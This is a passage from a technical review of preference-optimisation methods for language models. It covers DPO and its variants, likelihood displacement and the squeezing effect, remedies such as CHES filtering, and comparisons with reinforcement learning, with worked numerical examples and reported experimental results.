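| PVminerLLM2 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 85.5 |

IPO, Cal-DPO and DPO all made the fine-tuned model worse, and DPO and IPO differed by 16 points on codes. The standard deviations on codes were below 2 points for all the preference losses, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. SimPO did not converge.

Fodeh and colleagues argue that these losses spread the learning signal over the many tokens that both responses share. For DPO, this can be only part of the explanation, because tokens before the first difference have the same log-probability in both responses and so cancel from the margin and its gradient. The researchers' own breakdown suggests that DPO's main problem was that it lowered the probability of the correct answer. Starting from DPO, giving more weight to the important tokens raised the average of the three scores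 from 72.7 to 75.4, and adding a supervised term for chosen tokens with low probability raised it to 78.8.

DPO-Positive, the best of the existing losses here, also discourages lowering the chosen response's probability. In Li's experiment, DPO-Positive came second to ORPO, which includes a supervised term on the chosen response. Such a term may help when one exact answer is correct and the rejected response closely resembles it. In chat, however, keeping the supervised term after a separate supervised stage lowered ORPO's AlpacaEval score from 24.1 to 13.4 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

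### What would reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement could come from tuning. When researchers searched many settings, the best pairwise losses performed similarly, in both Gorbatovski and colleagues' work and the earlier comparison of DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO. Li used fixed settings, and Fodeh and colleagues describe no separate search for each loss, so their larger gaps may partly reflect settings that suited some losses better than others. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found DPO more stable and more effective than its variants for adapting models to individual users' writing styles. That result may depend on the task as well as the settings.

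The data could matter as well. UltraFeedback pairs usually contain two different answers, while the medical pairs differ in a few tokens. To test this directly, researchers could train with each loss from the same fine-tuned model, using the same prompts and chosen responses, and vary how closely the rejected responses resemble the chosen ones. They would tune every loss on separate validation data and repeat the best settings with enough working seeds to detect a difference of 1 or 2 points. If the gaps between losses disappeared after tuning, the earlier differences came mainly from the settings. If the gaps remained only for near-identical pairs, developers would need to choose the loss to suit the data.

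## Why can the preferred response become less probable during training?

On the near-identical medical pairs, DPO appears to have lowered the probability of the correct answers it was meant to favour. The loss allows this because the margin grows even when both responses become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss improves. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

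### A one-token example

A language model represents the text so far as a vector called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. Suppose the only possible answers to a prompt are No, Never and Yes, and an annotator prefers No to Never. For simplicity, let the hidden state and the output vectors be single numbers, and let each logit include a fixed constant that sets the token's starting probability.

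The output vectors are 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes. The margin depends on the logit of No minus the logit of Never, so its slope with respect to the hidden state is 1 − 2 = −1, and training lowers the hidden state. A step of one unit has this effect:

| Token | Output vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 0.85 | −1 | 0.68 |
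| Never (rejected) | 2 | 0.10 | −2 | 0.03 |
| Yes | −1 | 0.05 | +1 | 0.29 |

"No" was 8.5 times as probable as "Never" and is now 23 times as probable. The margin has grown by 1, and the DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. But the model now gives the opposite answer almost six times as often.

The preferred response can become less probable because the logits share a hidden state. If training could change each logit separately, it would raise the logit of No, lower the logit of Never by the same amount and leave the logit of Yes unchanged. The chosen token, No, would then always become more probable. A unit step would give probabilities of 0.96 for No and 0.02 each for Never and Yes.

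Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to respond with one token indicating agreement or disagreement. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the preferred token's starting probability and its lowest probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

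| Model | Chosen, rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No with a leading space, Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |
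| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of sure, Maybe, No, Never |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the chosen token went to harmless variants of it. When they had similar meanings, much of the lost probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The chosen token also lost probability when Razin and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning or used IPO instead of DPO. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, long responses or the fine-tuning stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, even without the fine-tuning.

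### When the chosen response falls

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. DPO gives them weights of $+w$ and $-w$, so a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the chosen log-probability by

$$\eta\, w \left( \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r \right)$$

The first term comes from raising the chosen response, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected one. The chosen response loses probability if $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_r$ to be longer. A rejected response tends to have a longer gradient when it has more tokens or less probable ones. If the two responses are identical, their gradients cancel, so the chosen response does not lose probability.

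In the one-token example, both terms are zero at the start because the output vector of No happens to equal the average output vector, which is 0.85 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1. Once Yes gains some probability, the average drops below 1 and the probability of No begins to fall.

Computing these gradients for every pair would be expensive, so Razin and colleagues looked for a simpler measure. They analysed a simplified model in which training can change every hidden state and output vector directly. For one-token responses, with output vectors $W$, the chosen token falls faster the larger this quantity is:

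$$\langle W_c, W_r \rangle + \sum_{z \neq c,\, r} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \langle W_z,\, W_c - W_r \rangle$$

The log-probability of any other token $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_c - W_r \rangle$, apart from a term that is the same for all tokens. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of "No", and the update can make the opposite answer, "Yes", more probable.

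Longer responses add another route. The model uses the same output vectors at every position, so lowering a token after one prefix also changes its logit after every other prefix. The size of this change depends on the inner product of the two hidden states. Razin and colleagues sum the hidden states over each response and define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2, \qquad H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{x,\, y_{<t}}$$

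where $h_{x,\, y_{<t}}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $t$. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. If $H_c = (3, 1)$ and $H_r = (3, 2)$, the score is 11 − 10 = +1. If $H_r = (1, -2)$, it is 1 − 10 = −9. The exact formula multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive and set them all to one, so the score is an approximation even within their simplified model.

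"Unintentional Unalignment" tested the CHES score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. It ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the groups' order by score exactly matched their order by how the probability of the chosen responses changed. Those responses became more probable in the low-scoring groups and much less probable in the high-scoring ones. Edit distance, which measures how much two texts differ, did not predict displacement. It may still matter for pairs whose responses are much more alike than UltraFeedback's, such as the medical pairs.

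Long rejected responses tend to have high scores because the hidden states of different responses usually have positive inner products. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of these products were positive. Filtering a dataset by the unnormalised score therefore also changes its length distribution, and Razin and colleagues filtered data with a length-normalised version.

### How refusal training reduced refusals

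Displacement is most worrying when training is supposed to make a model safer. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model generated two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above other responses, used a reward model to break ties, and then trained each model on its pairs with DPO.

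The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only goal here, so the drop was not the trade-off developers often accept to make a model more helpful.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair, like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", lowers the probability of both refusals and shifts some of it to compliant responses. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone also reduced the refusal rate.

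When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, DPO no longer reduced refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. DPO also worked without displacement on a separate set of responses written by other models and labelled by people. So DPO can teach refusal if the pairs contrast refusing with complying. A developer could probably use refusal labels to find many of the bad pairs without computing CHES.

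### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement through the softmax. A negative weight on one token raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable of these can gain probability while the rest lose it along with the penalised token. The table shows one unit step with a weight of −1 in an example with three tokens whose logits can change independently.

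| Token | Before | After lowering C | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

When training lowers the probability of the improbable token C, the probability of B also falls, although training did not target it, and only the likely token A gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the penalised token is already improbable and the distribution has a sharp peak. If training instead lowers the probability of A, the lost probability is spread over B and C.

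In DPO, the effect cannot occur at the first token where the two responses differ, because the positive and negative pushes on all other tokens cancel there. After that point the rejected tokens follow a different prefix, and nothing balances the negative push. Whether it also reaches the chosen response depends on the parameters that the two prefixes share. For a step on text $u$ and its effect on text $o$, Ren and Sutherland write

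$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o, u)\, G(u)$$

Here $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of $u$, $K$ measures how strongly changing those logits affects the logits of $o$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The analysis assumes that the relative sizes of these influences stay fairly stable during training.

DPO's gradient weight does little to prevent squeezing. The weight depends on log-ratios, which are zero at the start of training, so it starts at $\beta/2$ even for a rejected response that the model would almost never write. Such responses are common in offline data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also attributes squeezing in vision-language models to rejected responses that were already easy to rule out.

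To test this account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, of paraphrases of both, and of unrelated text. All of these fell during DPO. The chosen responses fell more slowly than their paraphrases, which in turn fell more slowly than paraphrases of rejected responses. Only the model's top predictions became more probable. Ren and Sutherland measured this by summing the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the chosen response, and the sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model now gave much more probability to tokens that were already likely, whether or not annotators would have liked them. This could explain why some models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

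One remedy is to fine-tune on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable. The resulting model was at first slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning 47% of comparisons between them. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%, respectively, so the measured benefit depends heavily on the judge.

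Squeezing cannot be the whole explanation, because the refusal experiment used responses the model had just written. Sampling from the policy makes very improbable rejected responses less common, but it can also produce many pairs of similar responses.

### When displacement is harmless

Even a perfect policy gives some chosen responses less probability than the reference policy did. In the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good response, the fair response is the chosen response when the dataset pairs it with the poor one. But its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292 at the optimum for $\beta = 1$, because the good response gains so much probability.

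A more general argument uses the forward KL. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

When responses are sampled from the reference policy, their average change in log-probability is negative as soon as the trained policy differs from the reference. In the three-response example, this average is −0.33 at the optimum, although the average reward has almost doubled. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, which makes those responses resemble its typical output. We should therefore expect their average log-probability to fall somewhat, as Rafailov and colleagues predicted from their token-level account of DPO.

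A few tokens can also cause a sequence log-probability to fall. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured token log-ratios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most lay between −2.5 and +2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. Suppose three tokens in a 200-token response have log-ratios of −10 and each of the others has +0.1. The total is −10.3, so the response has become about 30,000 times less probable, although 197 of its 200 tokens have become more probable. Im and colleagues offer this as a reason why DPO can improve a model's writing while the chosen responses lose probability.

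Harmless displacement is probably common in ordinary chat training, where many answers are acceptable and DPO usually raises benchmark scores. The risk of harm is greater when a task has one correct answer or when the nearest alternative to the chosen response is dangerous.

### Remedies that change the loss

Four remedies change the balance between raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one. Let $s_c$ and $s_r$ be the two log-ratios.

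- A supervised term adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ to the DPO loss.
- DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts $\lambda \max(0, -s_c)$ from the margin. This has an effect only while the chosen response is less probable than under the reference policy.
- DPO-Shift replaces the margin with $s_c - f s_r$, where $f$ lies between zero and one.
- The penalty of Im and colleagues holds the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value. With $\bar\pi$ for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, it is

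$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)^2$$

The next table applies them to a pair in which both responses have become less probable, with $s_c = -2$, $s_r = -6$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Each response has 20 tokens, with a typical token probability of 0.65 under the reference policy. Im and colleagues combine their penalty with length-normalised DPO, where $\beta = 2$ gives the same preference gradient for 20-token responses as $\beta = 0.1$ does without normalisation.

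| Loss | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.040 | −0.040 | 1.0 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | +0.043 | −0.034 | 1.25 |
| Total-probability penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.051 | −0.031 | 1.6 |
| Supervised term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | +0.140 | −0.040 | 3.5 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | +0.387 | −0.065 | 6.0 |

The ratio shows how large $g_c \cdot g_r$ can get before the chosen response becomes less probable. The limit is $\|g_c\|^2$ under DPO and $6\|g_c\|^2$ under DPO-Positive with these settings. The coefficients are illustrative, so the order of the rows does not rank the losses.

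In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the supervised term kept refusals from falling, although filtering raised the refusal rate further. The term also helped on the medical task but hurt ORPO's chat scores. Its weight stays constant while the weight of the DPO term shrinks, so late in training the model can end up simply imitating the chosen responses.

A model can lose accuracy on some tasks even when the chosen responses stay about as probable as before. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model using length-normalised DPO with a supervised term, over eight random seeds. The chosen responses stayed close to their starting log-probability, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering the rejected ones. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on extracting fields from financial filings, 3.5 points on writing tool calls, and 30 points on sorting queries into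 five categories, a task that the preference data did not cover. There was no run without the supervised term, so accuracy might have fallen further without it.

DPO-Positive targets the problem more narrowly, because it acts only on chosen responses whose probability has already fallen. The evidence for it is mixed, because it only partly reversed the damage DPO caused on the medical task, and its lead on GSM8K was not significant after correction.

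In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove that the chosen log-probability after one step of their method differs from its value after a DPO step by an amount proportional to $(1 - f)\, g_c \cdot g_r$. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, $g_c \cdot g_r$ was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so the method would help on those pairs. But the margin between the two responses would grow more slowly for 82% of pairs. Suppose $\|g_c\|^2 = 1$, $g_c \cdot g_r = 1.2$ and $\|g_r\|^2 = 2$. Lowering $f$ from 1 to 0.8 turns the change in the chosen log-probability from −0.20 to +0.04 per unit of weighted step, and reduces the growth of the margin from 0.60 to 0.44. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to one, and they report better chat results than with DPO. Part of DPO's derivation no longer holds for their method, since $\log Z(x)$ cancels only when the two log-ratios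 have equal coefficients.

When Im and colleagues added the total-probability penalty to DPO, it kept the chosen responses at about their original probability. When they added it to SimPO, it mainly made the rejected responses less probable. They report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their modified DPO also normalises for length, so comparing it with plain DPO does not isolate the penalty's effect.

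However, the total probability of a pair should sometimes change. In the three-response example, the poor and fair responses together have a probability of 0.80 under the reference policy but only 0.47 at the optimum, where the good response has the remaining 0.53. A penalty that preserves the pair's total therefore discourages the needed increase in the good response's probability. Cal-DPO's fixed targets for each log-ratio have the same weakness.

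### Filtering similar pairs

Filtering by CHES removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement and leaves the loss function unchanged. The best evidence for filtering is the refusal experiment, but filtering discarded at least 85% of the data there. Losing that much data may be acceptable when most pairs compare two refusals. In other datasets, the pairs with similar responses may carry the most precise information, such as which of two nearly identical solutions contains the error.

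In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection and propose a way to keep such pairs. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. A change that makes both responses less probable doesn't count as progress, even if it widens the margin. They report improvements on models from five families. They apply the method to pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model, which aren't necessarily the pairs with high CHES scores.

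### Negative advantages in reinforcement learning

GRPO also lowers the probability of some responses, because every response with a below-average reward has a negative advantage. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that received both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers and then reset the model. The correct answers became less probable for some questions and barely more probable for many others. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement.

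Setting the negative advantages to zero usually made the correct answers gain far more probability. The questions with the smallest gains under GRPO often had incorrect answers that were almost right, or that gave the right result in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer, including correct steps that also appear in the correct answers. The problem may be worst on prompts that the model mostly solves. For example, if seven of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65.

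Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty on selected tokens. Using hidden states much as CHES does, they scored each token in a wrong answer by how much lowering its probability would also lower the probability of the correct answers. In a wrong answer about odd prime numbers, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. Removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens increased the correct answers' gains more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs.

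| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains all go in the same direction but are small for benchmarks of this size. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.7 points, nearly the whole gain of the Qwen2.5-Math model. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain depends on solving five more problems on another benchmark, AMC.

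*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) later applies this analysis to models that call a search tool, and derives that the harm grows when wrong responses are improbable or resemble correct ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework behind the squeezing effect to GRPO and uses a score to identify harmful tokens before the update.

These findings don't mean that developers should drop negative advantages. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with positive advantages only, its average accuracy was 39.8%, 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO. That gap is also small for these benchmarks, but it doesn't support removing negative advantages, even though the correct answers gained more probability without them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues for penalising wrong answers.

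The three-token example shows how penalties alone can help. If A is a wrong answer with probability 0.70 and B is the correct one with probability 0.25, lowering A's probability raises B's to 0.36, although nothing rewards B directly. Reinforcement learning samples its wrong answers from a recent policy, so they are often likely ones such as A. Offline preference data contain more unlikely rejected responses such as C, and penalising these helps only the response that was already most probable. Penalising a common mistake can therefore improve a model that already gives the right answer a fair probability, but the penalty does not identify which alternative is right.

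### What to monitor

The loss, the margin and the share of correctly ordered pairs can all improve during catastrophic displacement, so developers need to record the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately. Many training programs instead report the two implicit rewards, which are the log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen reward of −1 means a log-ratio of −10, so the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable. If the fall is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token's probability drops by only about 5%. Logging the lowest token log-ratio as well shows whether the fall is spread out or comes from a few tokens.

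A negative chosen log-ratio means that the policy gives the chosen response less probability than the reference policy does, and that other responses have gained probability, but it doesn't identify which ones. If the rejected log-ratio is much lower still, the model has learned to tell the two responses apart but may have shifted probability towards responses outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues found the same decline on held-out pairs, so the log-ratios for those pairs are worth tracking too.

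In practice, a negative chosen reward can be a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that training has damaged the model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for a 9-billion-parameter customer-service model. The configurations with a positive chosen reward improved task performance, while those with a negative one made the model lose earlier abilities, even though their margins were larger. However, the study used only 161 preference pairs and one benchmark, and the forward KL argument shows that a good policy can also have a negative average chosen reward.

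The chosen reward can also stay flat while a model gets worse, as it did in the run that lost 30 points on sorting queries. The log-probability of correct answers on the affected tasks was a better indicator in that study. It fell by 0.15 per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on sorting, and the losses in accuracy ranked the tasks in the same order. These measurements need to be made at the same numerical precision, because margins in that study differed by a factor of up to 3.4 between the 4-bit model used in training and the 16-bit version. To find out which responses gained probability, developers have to sample new responses during training and check them, for example by counting refusals.

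## Do offline preference losses and reinforcement learning reach the same policy?

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model lead to the same policy, because both are designed to find the optimum of the same KL-regularised objective. This holds under four conditions: people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the optimal policy, the preference data cover every relevant response, and training finds the minimum of the loss. Language model training meets none of these conditions fully. In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning has produced the better policy, but in theory DPO should do better in some cases.

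### When the two methods agree

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with a log-ratio in place of the reward. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider a reward model that can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy's log-probabilities. Both methods then select the same reward function, and reinforcement learning only converts it back into the corresponding policy. The proof holds for any number of preference pairs. With a reference policy, it also requires that the network can represent the optimum.

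If only the Bradley-Terry condition fails, DPO and reinforcement learning still reach the same policy. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, fitting a reward model leads to the same error as DPO. The two methods reach different policies when one of the other three conditions fails.

### Responses missing from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a good answer, a mediocre answer and gibberish. The data compare only the first two, and people prefer the good answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the good answer has gained a factor of $e$ over the mediocre one. Both policies in this table satisfy that:

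| Response | Reference | Optimum if gibberish has reward 0 | Another policy with the same DPO loss | Reward minus KL penalty under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (reward 1) | 0.495 | 0.727 | 0.073 | +2.91 |
| Mediocre (reward 0) | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.027 | +2.91 |
| Gibberish | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.900 | its reward − 4.50 |

As in the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good response, the DPO loss does not push the model away from the second policy, while reinforcement learning would correct it through sampling. Each sample of gibberish incurs a KL penalty of $\log(0.9/0.01) = 4.50$, so reinforcement learning would stay at this policy only if the reward model gave gibberish a score of 7.4. The reward model was not trained on gibberish either, so it could make such an error, but the score would be far outside the range of rewards in the data.

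Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use an extreme version in which the reference policy never produces the third response. A policy that gives this response a probability of 0.9 can still minimise the DPO loss, but no finite reward can lead reinforcement learning to it. They conclude that the policies reinforcement learning can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. This is consistent with the equivalence proof, which lets the reward model score unseen responses as freely as DPO does.

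In another experiment, which trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too high, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can go wrong even when its implicit reward is nearly correct on every response the reference policy produces. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on each of these responses. Each then has $e^{-0.1/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, or 37% of it at $\beta = 0.1$. The remaining 63% of the total probability can go to responses that the reference policy never produces, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

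Their guarantee for DPO depends on a coverage constant, the largest ratio between any policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. If the reference policy gives each token of a single 100-token response a probability of 0.1, this constant is at least $10^{100}$. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the guarantee for reinforcement learning needs coverage only for policies within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference. This condition is weaker, but it still allows very large ratios. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 20, so a policy could give half its probability to a response with a reference probability of about $10^{-18}$.

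Song and colleagues tested their explanation with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on the same pairs as DPO but also samples responses from the current policy and applies a KL penalty to them. These samples need no labels or reward model. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
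| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The sampled penalty improved the summaries and kept the policy closer to the reference. But HyPO's win rates were still below published results for PPO, so missing regularisation explains only part of the gap.

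Probability that moves to unseen responses sometimes goes to good ones. In another experiment, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 shared features and left the best response out of the preference data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised the probability of the unseen best response. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

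### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

Even with full coverage, DPO and reinforcement learning can reach different policies if the network is too restricted. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

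Their example has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, which raises the logit of the middle response and lowers that of the best one by the same amount. The worst response's logit is fixed. The data contain unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At $\beta = 1$, the methods reach these policies:

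| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare middle and worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare best and middle | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

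In the second row, DPO fits the frequent comparison by raising the probability of the middle response, which lowers the probability of the best one. The average reward falls below that of the reference policy, even though every label is correct and every response has a probability of at least one third before training. Reinforcement learning depends on the reward, not on how often each pair appears, so it avoids this failure when the reward is accurate.

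Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a variable to each training response's implicit reward. A penalty restricts these variables to the part of the reward that cannot change the policy, judged by the policy's gradients at the reference. In the example, AuxDPO splits the rewards of 3, 2 and 1 into a part the policy can express (+0.5, −0.5 and 0) and a part it cannot (2.5, 2.5 and 1). The pair counts then no longer affect the result. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO produces the policy in the fourth row, which still falls short of reinforcement learning because the split is accurate only near the reference policy.

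The AuxDPO experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The base model answered 25.4% correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, and training on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The experiments also included IPO and DPO-Positive but no reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the policy that reinforcement learning would find. AuxDPO's extra variables could also help in other ways, for example by absorbing labelling errors.

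### Cases that favour DPO

Reinforcement learning has a second network that can fail, the reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods on the KL-regularised objective, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | equal | DPO is at least as good |
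| Policy cannot | reinforcement learning is at least as good | either can win |

In an example that covers both unequal cases, two good responses have a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. A restricted network can only give the bad response a score halfway between the scores of the two good ones.

Under this restriction, DPO doesn't change the policy. Raising one good response above the bad one pushes the other good response below it, and the two effects cancel. Reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ gives more than 99.9% of the probability to one of the good responses, so the policy almost never produces the bad response or the other good one.

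If the reward model has the restriction instead, it learns the same score for all three responses. Reinforcement learning then stays at the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

The sizes of the networks determine which case is more realistic. Developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which favours DPO. But the policy's task is harder, because at every token it must account for the reward of all possible continuations, while a reward model only scores the finished response.

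With limited data, this extra complexity can make DPO's implicit reward less accurate. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task where the reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's squared error is of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. For $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the second quantity is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. However, to reach this error, the reward model needs an estimator that searches over sets of features, which is generally slow. For a faster estimator, the guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which exceeds $d/n$ once the dataset is large enough for their lower bound on DPO's error to apply.

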